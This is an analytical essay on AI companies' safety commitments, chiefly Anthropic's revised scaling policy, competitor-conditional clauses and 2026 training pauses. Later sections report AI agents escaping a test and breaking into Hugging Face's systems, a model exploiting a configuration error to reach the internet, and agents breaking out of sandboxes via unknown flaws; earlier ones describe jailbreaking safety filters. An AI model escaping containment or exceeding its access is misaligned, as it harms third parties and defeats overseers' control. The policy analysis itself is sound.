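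A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that developers are cautious only while they act cautiously, so a company that drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless rival is no longer cautious. The benefit of keeping Anthropic in the race depends on it being safer than whoever would replace it, and it loses some of that advantage each time it matches a rival's speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept the general point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

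### What rivals would do with a pause

Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He expects it would energise them and probably help them raise money and hire staff. A pause might also make a negotiated slowdown less likely, because a company's proposal to slow down is more credible when that company is ahead.

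This is why he denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But each side also gains in a prisoner's dilemma when the other holds back alone. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the rival would prefer a joint pause to a race. If it wouldn't, the companies are in a deadlock, and no promise by Anthropic would change the rival's mind.

Anthropic's documents differ on whether the race is a coordination problem. The policy points to a "collective action problem", which implies that developers would be better off if they all held back. Karnofsky doesn't see the race that way. Stopping alone looks unattractive on either view, but only the policy's view implies that developers have much to gain from promising to stop if others do.

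Several critics worried that a company helps cause a race by expecting its rivals to race. One compared the old promise to stop to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack does no good, but a credible threat to retaliate may prevent the attack. Similarly, stopping in the middle of a race may be pointless, even though a credible promise to stop could have prevented the race.

The comparison works for some rivals but not for others. Retaliation hurts an attacker, whereas a company that stops alone rewards a rival that wants to race. A threat to race if the rival does would be closer to deterrence. But a rival with the payoffs of an assurance game will wait if it is confident that others will, and Anthropic has given it less reason for that confidence. Karnofsky replies that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.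 He may well mean this, but rivals have to rely on what Anthropic promises in public.

Two delays in 2026 offer a little evidence of how rivals react to a pause. OpenAI paused its largest training run in August, and Anthropic later postponed the start of a training run by two months. It would support Karnofsky's view if rivals brought their own releases forward or recruited the delayed company's staff and customers, and count against it if they spent the time on safeguards of their own. Delays this short can't settle the question, because a rival may need more than a few weeks to change its plans.

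### Whether a company can lead from behind

Anthropic also argues that responsible developers who fell behind would "lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". This is plausible because some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, and governments and customers may pay less attention to a company whose products are out of date.

But a developer doesn't always need a lead to influence its rivals. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in September 2023. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered stronger than Anthropic's own model. Anthropic counts this as one of the policy's successes, though both companies might have adopted such frameworks anyway.

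Amodei describes another way to influence rivals in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A visible pause might make this work better, as long as talented people still wanted to work at Anthropic. According to thezvi, Amodei himself admits that a company can encourage better practices from second place. That is hard to reconcile with a remark that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, attributes to Anthropic in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "you can't do safety from second place".

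Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for its mission. If so, it has lost commercial ground through restraint before and remained influential. The premise is more plausible for a pause of several years than for one of two months. One could test it by checking how much important safety research needed the newest models, and whether rivals copy safety practices less often from companies that have fallen behind.

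### The grey zone

The original policy assumed that around the time a model became dangerous enough that Anthropic had to act, the evidence of danger would be strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act as well.

In practice, there is a wide grey zone, as Karnofsky calls it, in which a developer can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove that someone could use the models to make a weapon. Laboratory trials are more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

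Suppose a company can call a model safe only if it shows that the chance of serious misuse is below 1 percent, while governments will act only on evidence that the chance is above 50 percent. A company that must pause whenever it can't show low risk might have to stay paused while the estimated chance rose from 1 percent to 50. Karnofsky expects a pause in this period to look like "crying wolf".

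Ambiguous evidence about a model's risks doesn't by itself show that a pause would fail to alert people. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while still justifying the model's release wouldn't get the same reaction. When the evidence is unclear, people may learn more from a decision that disadvantages the developer than from a document.

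How much others learn from a pause depends on what they think of the company. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the company would pause 60 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were harmless. Seeing a pause should raise the minister's estimate to 60 percent. But if the minister thinks the company is alarmist and would pause for half of all harmless models, the estimate should rise only to 23 percent.

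Karnofsky's argument is stronger against an automatic rule than against pausing in general. A company that must pause whenever it can't prove low risk will pause over many harmless models, so outsiders learn little when it does. They would learn more from a company that paused rarely and by choice. Karnofsky does think stopping alone could be right in some future circumstances. He has written a private document about them, but he doubts anyone can define them well enough in advance to base a commitment on them.

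Another commenter thought the grey zone was a reason for more caution, not for abandoning red lines, because if nobody can measure the risk, no company knows which model will be destructive. Karnofsky replied that flexible commitments aren't necessarily more reckless than strict ones, and that he thinks the new policy will do more to reduce risk worldwide. They disagree partly about values, because the same uncertainty can justify waiting or continuing depending on how much weight one gives to the worst outcome. Whether a pause would persuade governments is a factual question. Researchers could ask officials how they would interpret one, although their answers may not predict what they would do.

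Karnofsky and Anthropic both cite the lack of political interest in strict regulation. GovAI replies that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for such regulation. A commenter pointed out that the European Union's Code of Practice already has developers proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. That resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew, though the developer still decides whether the risks are acceptable.

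### Targets that are out of reach

Karnofsky's remaining argument would apply even if every rival behaved well. He thinks the old policy worked when its targets were difficult but achievable, and did harm when they weren't.

Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are requests phrased so that a model ignores its safeguards. ASL-3 required strong protection against them, so researchers built Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. The filters created work for much of the company. Engineers had to run them cheaply, other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests and decide which customers to exempt, and partners selling the models elsewhere had to use the same filters. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, some teams would have treated this as a priority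 and others wouldn't, leaving the protection weak.

This is good evidence that the policy changed how Anthropic worked, though it comes from an employee who was closely involved and who isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Some other companies have built similar filters. They may have followed Anthropic's example, but Anthropic might have built its filters even without a policy.

Commenters disagreed about how well the filters work. One estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, citing a test in which a model gave instructions for making sarin. A researcher behind the test replied that the filters hadn't been meant to cover chemical weapons. The team later got past the biological filters after about 40 hours of work and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed. The filters seem to be a real obstacle, but a determined group could put in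 40 hours of work.

Karnofsky considers the policy's effect on security mixed. It made Anthropic work harder to stop thieves from copying its models, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. But it may also have drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements. Employees also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop skilled insiders.

The higher levels posed a bigger problem. By early 2026 Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need state-proof security within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down just as much. RAND, a research organisation that Anthropic cites, considers its highest security standard "currently not possible". Teams could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements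 and hope the deadline never came.

He also noticed "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting otherwise could force a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. To describe the incentive, let *x* be the probability, on the company's own evidence, that a model has crossed a threshold. Let *H* be the company's loss from treating a dangerous model as safe, and *K* its loss from declaring the threshold crossed. The company gains by making the declaration only if *x* is above *K*/*H*. If *K* is half of *H*, the company must be more than 50 percent sure. If dropping the pause makes *K* ten times smaller, it only has to be more than 5 percent sure.

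A commenter objected that Anthropic had solved the problem by removing the consequences. The commenter argued that commercial success and safety will still conflict, and that a company that finds it hard to be honest when honesty would cost it money may not deserve more freedom. Karnofsky replied that he had been describing an ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not a failure of governance.

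Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much danger the company removes after an honest declaration. Suppose a company under a strict policy admits to 20 percent of its dangerous models and stops all of those. Under a lenient policy it admits to 80 percent but takes weaker measures that remove only a share *m* of their danger. The lenient policy gives more protection only if 0.8*m* is greater than 0.2, so *m* has to be above 25 percent.

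Outside testers could check for the pressure Karnofsky describes by comparing their own conclusions with Anthropic's before and after the change. In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). One would expect this if declarations now had milder consequences for the company. But Anthropic's models had also become more capable, so the activation isn't clear evidence that the new policy made the company more candid.

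### Goals in place of requirements

Anthropic now tries to create the same urgency with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. The goals include exploring unconventional ways to protect its models, and keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because it can't meet it.

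Karnofsky compares this to a five-kilometre race, where trying to beat a personal best is more useful than trying to set a world record. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders publicly supported a goal. A team that misses a roadmap goal will still face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. He admits that these pressures are weaker than a threat to stop training, and that he can't be confident they will work.

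Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks better than outsiders do and met it almost three months early, which is some evidence in his favour. It built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological filters between April and September 2026. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, and a company can meet many targets on time by picking ones it would have reached anyway. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also promise minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, a promise that would be harder to keep just by choosing easy targets.

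### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky wants people to judge the new policy on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Many commenters thought this ignored people who had relied on the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of it. Anthropic had also repeated the promise in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), while making other parts of the policy more flexible.

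Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he noted that the company could always revise its policy, and that the original 2023 proposal for such policies allowed a company to continue if reckless rivals did. He had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Critics quoted an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He replied that he had been explaining what the policy said, not whether it would change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

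Under the narrow definition of breach, Anthropic revised its promise rather than breaking it, because by its own account it had not yet reached the higher safety levels when it made the change. That distinction doesn't help an engineer who joined in 2024 because Anthropic said it would stop. Habryka had long thought the promised security was unachievable and expected Anthropic to abandon the promise, yet he still holds the company responsible for making it. Judging the change on its merits, as Karnofsky asks, doesn't address that complaint, because someone can think the new policy is better and still trust Anthropic's next promise less.

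A related criticism is that a promise the company can drop when it becomes burdensome was never a constraint. Karnofsky replies that changing it was slow and difficult, and that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Both sides are partly right, because the promise could change Anthropic's conduct only where keeping it was less of a burden than breaking it. That seems to have been true of the jailbreak filters but not of a pause lasting years, and Karnofsky doesn't expect any leading company to slow down much because of a policy like this. The old promise therefore seems to have constrained Anthropic's ordinary safety work but not its decision to keep competing.

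Anthropic's retreat could also lead other companies to weaken their commitments. Many modelled their frameworks on its policy, and GovAI fears they will now follow without adding roadmaps or risk reports. Karnofsky thinks waiting would have been worse, because if Anthropic had kept the promise until the last moment, then used its exception and met no reaction, other developers would have learned that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He hopes they will instead compete to produce better risk reports.

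This prediction is one of the easiest to check, because METR could repeat its December 2025 count of the frameworks that contain conditions for halting development or deployment. A lower number would suggest that other companies had followed Anthropic, though new laws or incidents at individual companies could also explain a change.

GovAI's reviewers disliked the new policy at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, since they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

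Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise, such as a two-month delay for any model that crosses a threshold, whatever its rivals do. Such a promise could still turn out to be badly designed, which is Karnofsky's general worry about fixed commitments. But the downside would be limited and known in advance, and most of his case against stopping alone concerns a pause with no clear end.

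## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A commitment can depend on rivals in two ways. A loosening clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when rivals are lax, and a tightening clause obliges it to raise them when rivals are careful. Both give rivals a reason to be careful. If a rival cuts corners, developers with loosening clauses can follow it, so it gains less of an advantage. If it adds safeguards, developers with tightening clauses have to add them too, so it is less likely to bear the burden alone.

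### Clauses that loosen

METR's 2023 proposal for safety frameworks already let a company continue development if reckless rivals did. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency in which AI would help stop the danger, and only in consultation with government authorities.

The broader clause that replaced it in October 2024 required neither an emergency nor consultation. Loosening had first been justified as a way to help prevent a disaster, but was now acceptable because it would add only a little risk to what a rival had already created.

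*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reports that by October 2025 at least six companies had frameworks that measured risk partly against rivals' models. Four of the clauses it quotes work as follows.

| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
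| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with much the same abilities have weaker security | Lower the security level it recommends |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold |

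OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions, but the company has been rewriting its framework since August 2026. Google DeepMind has narrowed its clause. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the whole set of protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, though it still argued that some measures do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

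Meta's clause is unusual because it affects whether a model counts as dangerous. A model is critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies' models could each guide the same attack, the attack could still happen if one of them were unavailable, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. They compare it to a legal problem in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused his illness. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure there, but some courts would hold all five liable.

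### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's current policy has no clause for lowering its existing safeguards when a rival is lax. Its Appendix A lists three situations in which rivals' conduct obliges the company to do more.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| A clear lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
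| Careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs overall |
| A better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

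The two duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass Anthropic's threshold for greatly speeding up AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold so that it isn't crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define, but to apply Appendix A it has to judge whether its rivals will soon cross it.

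The appendix names no outside judge of whether its scenarios apply, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions about development and release, and the officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decisions afterwards. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

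The lead scenario is harder to enter than to leave. Anthropic needs clear evidence to take on the duty to delay, but the duty ends as soon as the company stops believing its lead is significant. Suppose it is four months ahead, considers a lead of less than two months insignificant, and needs eight months to build its safety argument. If its rivals keep advancing while it waits, it has to delay only two months and may then continue with six months of that work left.

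Even a four-month lead may be rare. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic decides whether rivals that close count as developing such a model "soon".

The scenario with careful competitors has a different weakness, which is that it requires strong evidence about all of them. If there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting that evidence about each, independently of the others, it has only a 24 percent chance of getting it about all four. A software blogger objects in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* to an earlier Anthropic pledge that, by his account, applied only if every rival slowed down too. He calls it "a pledge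 that never has to be kept", because one rival will never slow down. Appendix A is a little less fragile, since a careless company far behind the frontier doesn't count, but one at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from this duty.

The duty to match a better safeguard applies to ordinary models too, and a single competitor can trigger it. GovAI praises this duty for supporting a "race to the top" and encourages other companies to copy it. However, it can raise Anthropic's safeguards only to the level of the best that a rival has already built at an affordable cost. The blogger thezvi makes a related objection to Anthropic's general strategy of leading by example. He considers even Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate, and adds that the strategy draws other companies into racing to build superintelligence.

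### When one rival's safeguards are unknown

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals develop highly capable models within a few weeks of one another. One rival has shown convincingly that its safeguards are strong, but no outsider knows what safeguards the other has.

Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence about every competitor, so neither duty to delay applies. It may have to match the careful rival's individual safeguards if they are better than its own and practical to adopt, but it can continue development while it tries to match them.

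Anthropic must still carry out the plan that it says doesn't depend on rivals. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with rivals, its board and the Trust must approve. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and at least one outside expert must review the report. If Anthropic believes the risk is significant, it must say so even if it contributes little to that risk.

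But it doesn't need to show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which stops short of a commitment to pause. It has sometimes waited by choice, as when it delayed a training run in late 2026.

The same lack of information would have a different effect under OpenAI's 2025 clause. The table compares what the two companies' clauses imply about one close rival.

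| What the company knows about the rival | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards are strong | Keep full safeguards | Match the rival, delaying if necessary |
| Nothing reliable | Keep full safeguards | Follow its own plan, with no duty to delay |
| Its safeguards are weak | May lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Follow its own plan, with no duty to delay |

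OpenAI must confirm that a rival is lax before it can do less, whereas Anthropic has to do more only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic therefore has little incentive to find out how careful they are, since such evidence could oblige it to wait. A careful rival has a reason to publish evidence of its safeguards, because Anthropic would have no duty to wait if the rival kept them secret. Some of that evidence may eventually come from outside assessors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

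### When lowering safeguards adds little risk

Loosening clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Estimating it requires a baseline, which could be what people can do unaided, the models of some past year, or the developer's own previous model. Williams and colleagues consider such comparisons sensible in general, partly because a difference in risk is easier to estimate than the total. But they find it odd to use a competitor as the baseline. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because another airline has had more deaths.

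To use a loosening clause properly, a company has to establish that its rival's model has passed the relevant threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. Each is difficult to establish. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret. If a company has an 80 percent chance of being right at each step, given that it was right at the previous ones, it has only a 51 percent chance of being right about all three. Its errors are also likely to favor loosening, because companies tend to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and competition makes this bias worse.

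Whether the last claim is true depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk to stay the same. The attacker must know that the rival's model would help, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may go to the most famous model rather than the least protected one, or may lack the skills and computing power to run a rival's model. Two models with different strengths may also help an attacker more than either would alone.

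Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose two companies have ten million users each, and bad medical advice seriously harms 1 in a million users of the careful company's model and 3 in a million users of its rival's. Together, the two models seriously harm 40 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises to 60, even though its model is no worse than one already on the market. Other harms of this kind include models worsening users' mental health or assisting suicide attempts.

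The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each of two badly protected models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent. Escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of their separate risks.

A loosening clause is therefore easiest to defend when the harm requires a determined attacker who already has what he needs. A company could reasonably use it for one kind of misuse while keeping its full safeguards against accidents and loss of control. OpenAI's clause partly allows this, because it adjusts safeguards only in the capability area where the rival has fallen short. But a model can pose several kinds of risk even within one area.

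### One large drop or many small ones

Even if every company assessed marginal risk perfectly, safety standards could still collapse. Suppose six developers each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and then one drops to 60 percent. If the other five compare themselves with that developer, they can all lower their safeguards to its level at once, and each can truthfully say that its own change makes little difference to a determined attacker. Anthropic's old clause could have started this decline earlier, because it applied when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

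Standards can also erode slowly. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Suppose today's models together create a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, six developers each release two models a year, and every release raises the risk by 5 percent of its current level. Each developer considers that increase small.

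| Time | Total annual risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | – |
| After one year | 1.8% | 0.09 points |
| After two years | 3.2% | 0.15 points |
| After three years | 5.8% | 0.28 points |

No single release adds more than about a quarter of a percentage point, yet the total is almost six times as high after three years. The developers don't notice because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If they agreed that the industry's total must never exceed 1.2 percent, the fourth release would break the limit. But someone would have to estimate the total and decide who may use what remains below the limit, and no single company can do that for the others.

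Williams and colleagues think a company that weakens its safeguards could also increase its legal liability, though they don't offer a full legal analysis. By introducing the safeguards, the company acknowledged the risk, so it would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. If they are right, a company might be held liable for weakening its safeguards even when this added little to the overall risk.

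### Copying a rival that is hard to see

Loosening clauses resemble tit for tat, the strategy of acting safely at first and then copying the rival's last move. Both can deter a breach if the companies will compete again and care enough about later rounds.

Tit for tat also allows cooperation to resume, because when one player returns to keeping its promise, the other does too. OpenAI's clause has no rule for restoring safeguards once the rival improves. Nor do companies justify these clauses as punishment. They argue that stricter safeguards would do little good while a rival is lax, and that argument holds even if their response has no effect on the rival. Unlike a company trying to deter a rival, a company acting on this argument has no reason to announce its response in advance.

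Copying the other player's moves depends on seeing them correctly. Suppose two companies play tit for tat, and each mistakes a kept promise for a breach 5 percent of the time but never mistakes a breach for a kept promise. After the first mistake, one company retaliates against an innocent rival. The rival then retaliates, and they take turns breaking their promises until another mistake makes both break them at once. From then on, each copies the other's breach, so neither keeps its promise again. Reaching this point takes about 30 rounds on average, or about 7 if the error rate is 20 percent.

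OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival seems to prevent such a spiral, but it can fail for the same reason. Suppose two companies start with equally strong safeguards and take turns adjusting them. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 percent and lowers its own to 5 percent above its estimate, which is 94.5 percent of the rival's true level (1.05 × 0.9). After a dozen adjustments, safeguards are about half as strong as at the start, yet each company has believed throughout that it is the more careful one. With an error of 10 percent, a company would have to stay at least 11 percent above its estimate to stop the decline. This is a worst case, since OpenAI must also confirm rigorously that the rival's safeguards aren't comparable, and a real company might not lower its safeguards as far as the requirement allows.

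One remedy is for companies to overlook some apparent breaches, which would let them recover from mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a company that breaks its promise once gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If it then keeps its promise while the rival retaliates, it loses 3 in the next round. If the rival overlooks a share *g* of breaches, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so a single breach brings no net gain as long as *g* is at most one third and the companies value the next round about as much as this one. A clause could achieve something similar by requiring a company to ask its rival for an explanation and wait a few months before lowering any safeguard.

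Companies could also agree in advance on what each must do at a given level of capability, so that they have less to infer about one another. OpenAI proposed this on 30 November 2026, according to an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org (2026), *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. At each shared threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one test of whether a model has reached a threshold. It wants the first safety check to focus on how well people can monitor the model, but has not yet specified where the first threshold would be or what would count as passing.

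## How companies have behaved when commitments became costly

Two studies systematically score AI companies' promises. One looks for public evidence that companies kept their commitments to the White House. The other scores the texts of safety frameworks, so it measures what companies have promised, not whether they do it. Neither study covers 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly had to choose between safety work and speed.

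### Evidence of conduct after the White House commitments

By July 2024, 16 companies had signed the White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all of them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies earned about half the points overall, and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

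The average score was 53.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of those seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the later group. The gap may therefore be due more to being a leading developer than to signing early.

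Every company reported what its models can do, which the market rewards anyway. Companies scored highest, at 92.2 percent, on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, but many got those points because they make no such models. The eight that do averaged 83.9 percent. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

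The worst-kept commitment was to protect model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. The remaining five companies each earned at most two of the three points, so the average can't exceed 20.8 percent.

Companies could have behaved better than their scores suggest. A zero means that the researchers found no evidence, but only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish what the companies did, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Companies could also have behaved worse, because they got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although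 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also do not show that the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment, partly so that others can see which actions the companies would not have taken without it.

### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54 percent overall.

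| Area | Median | Matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to analyse some of the risks of frontier AI. In non-ideal theory's terms, low scores on risk analysis may partly reflect unfavourable conditions. That excuse is much weaker for governance. A company can appoint a senior risk officer without a scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was zero.

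Most of the frameworks are vague about the decisions that would cost companies the most. Companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and they often leave it unclear who has the final say. METR found that most frameworks contain conditions for halting, but a company can name a condition and still leave itself free to decide whether to halt. Vague wording also makes a breach hard to prove, so a short list of proven breaches is weak evidence that companies keep their word.

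A company can get a low score without breaking a promise, and it may do more, or less, than its framework requires. Only individual decisions show what companies do when a safeguard slows them down.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Most of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026 was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The table shows the extent of each decision.

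| Decision | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests that used AI agents |
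| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The public rollout | No known end date | The original Astra stayed available |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and cybersecurity tests of them | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Lower-risk training |

Two events led to the August pause, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In early August, OpenAI found it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

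Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI had yet to move a significant amount of work to more secure systems, while other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments four days later.

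Only part of this followed from an earlier commitment. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capability, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the Astra slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI slowed down more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, which is the kind of buffer Karnofsky had recommended. But the two-week pause in training came after the July break-in, which did not involve Astra, and no capability threshold clearly required it. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

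A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it would delay Astra's release. The evidence that training stopped is OpenAI's own statement.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This broader pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after what it counted as 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

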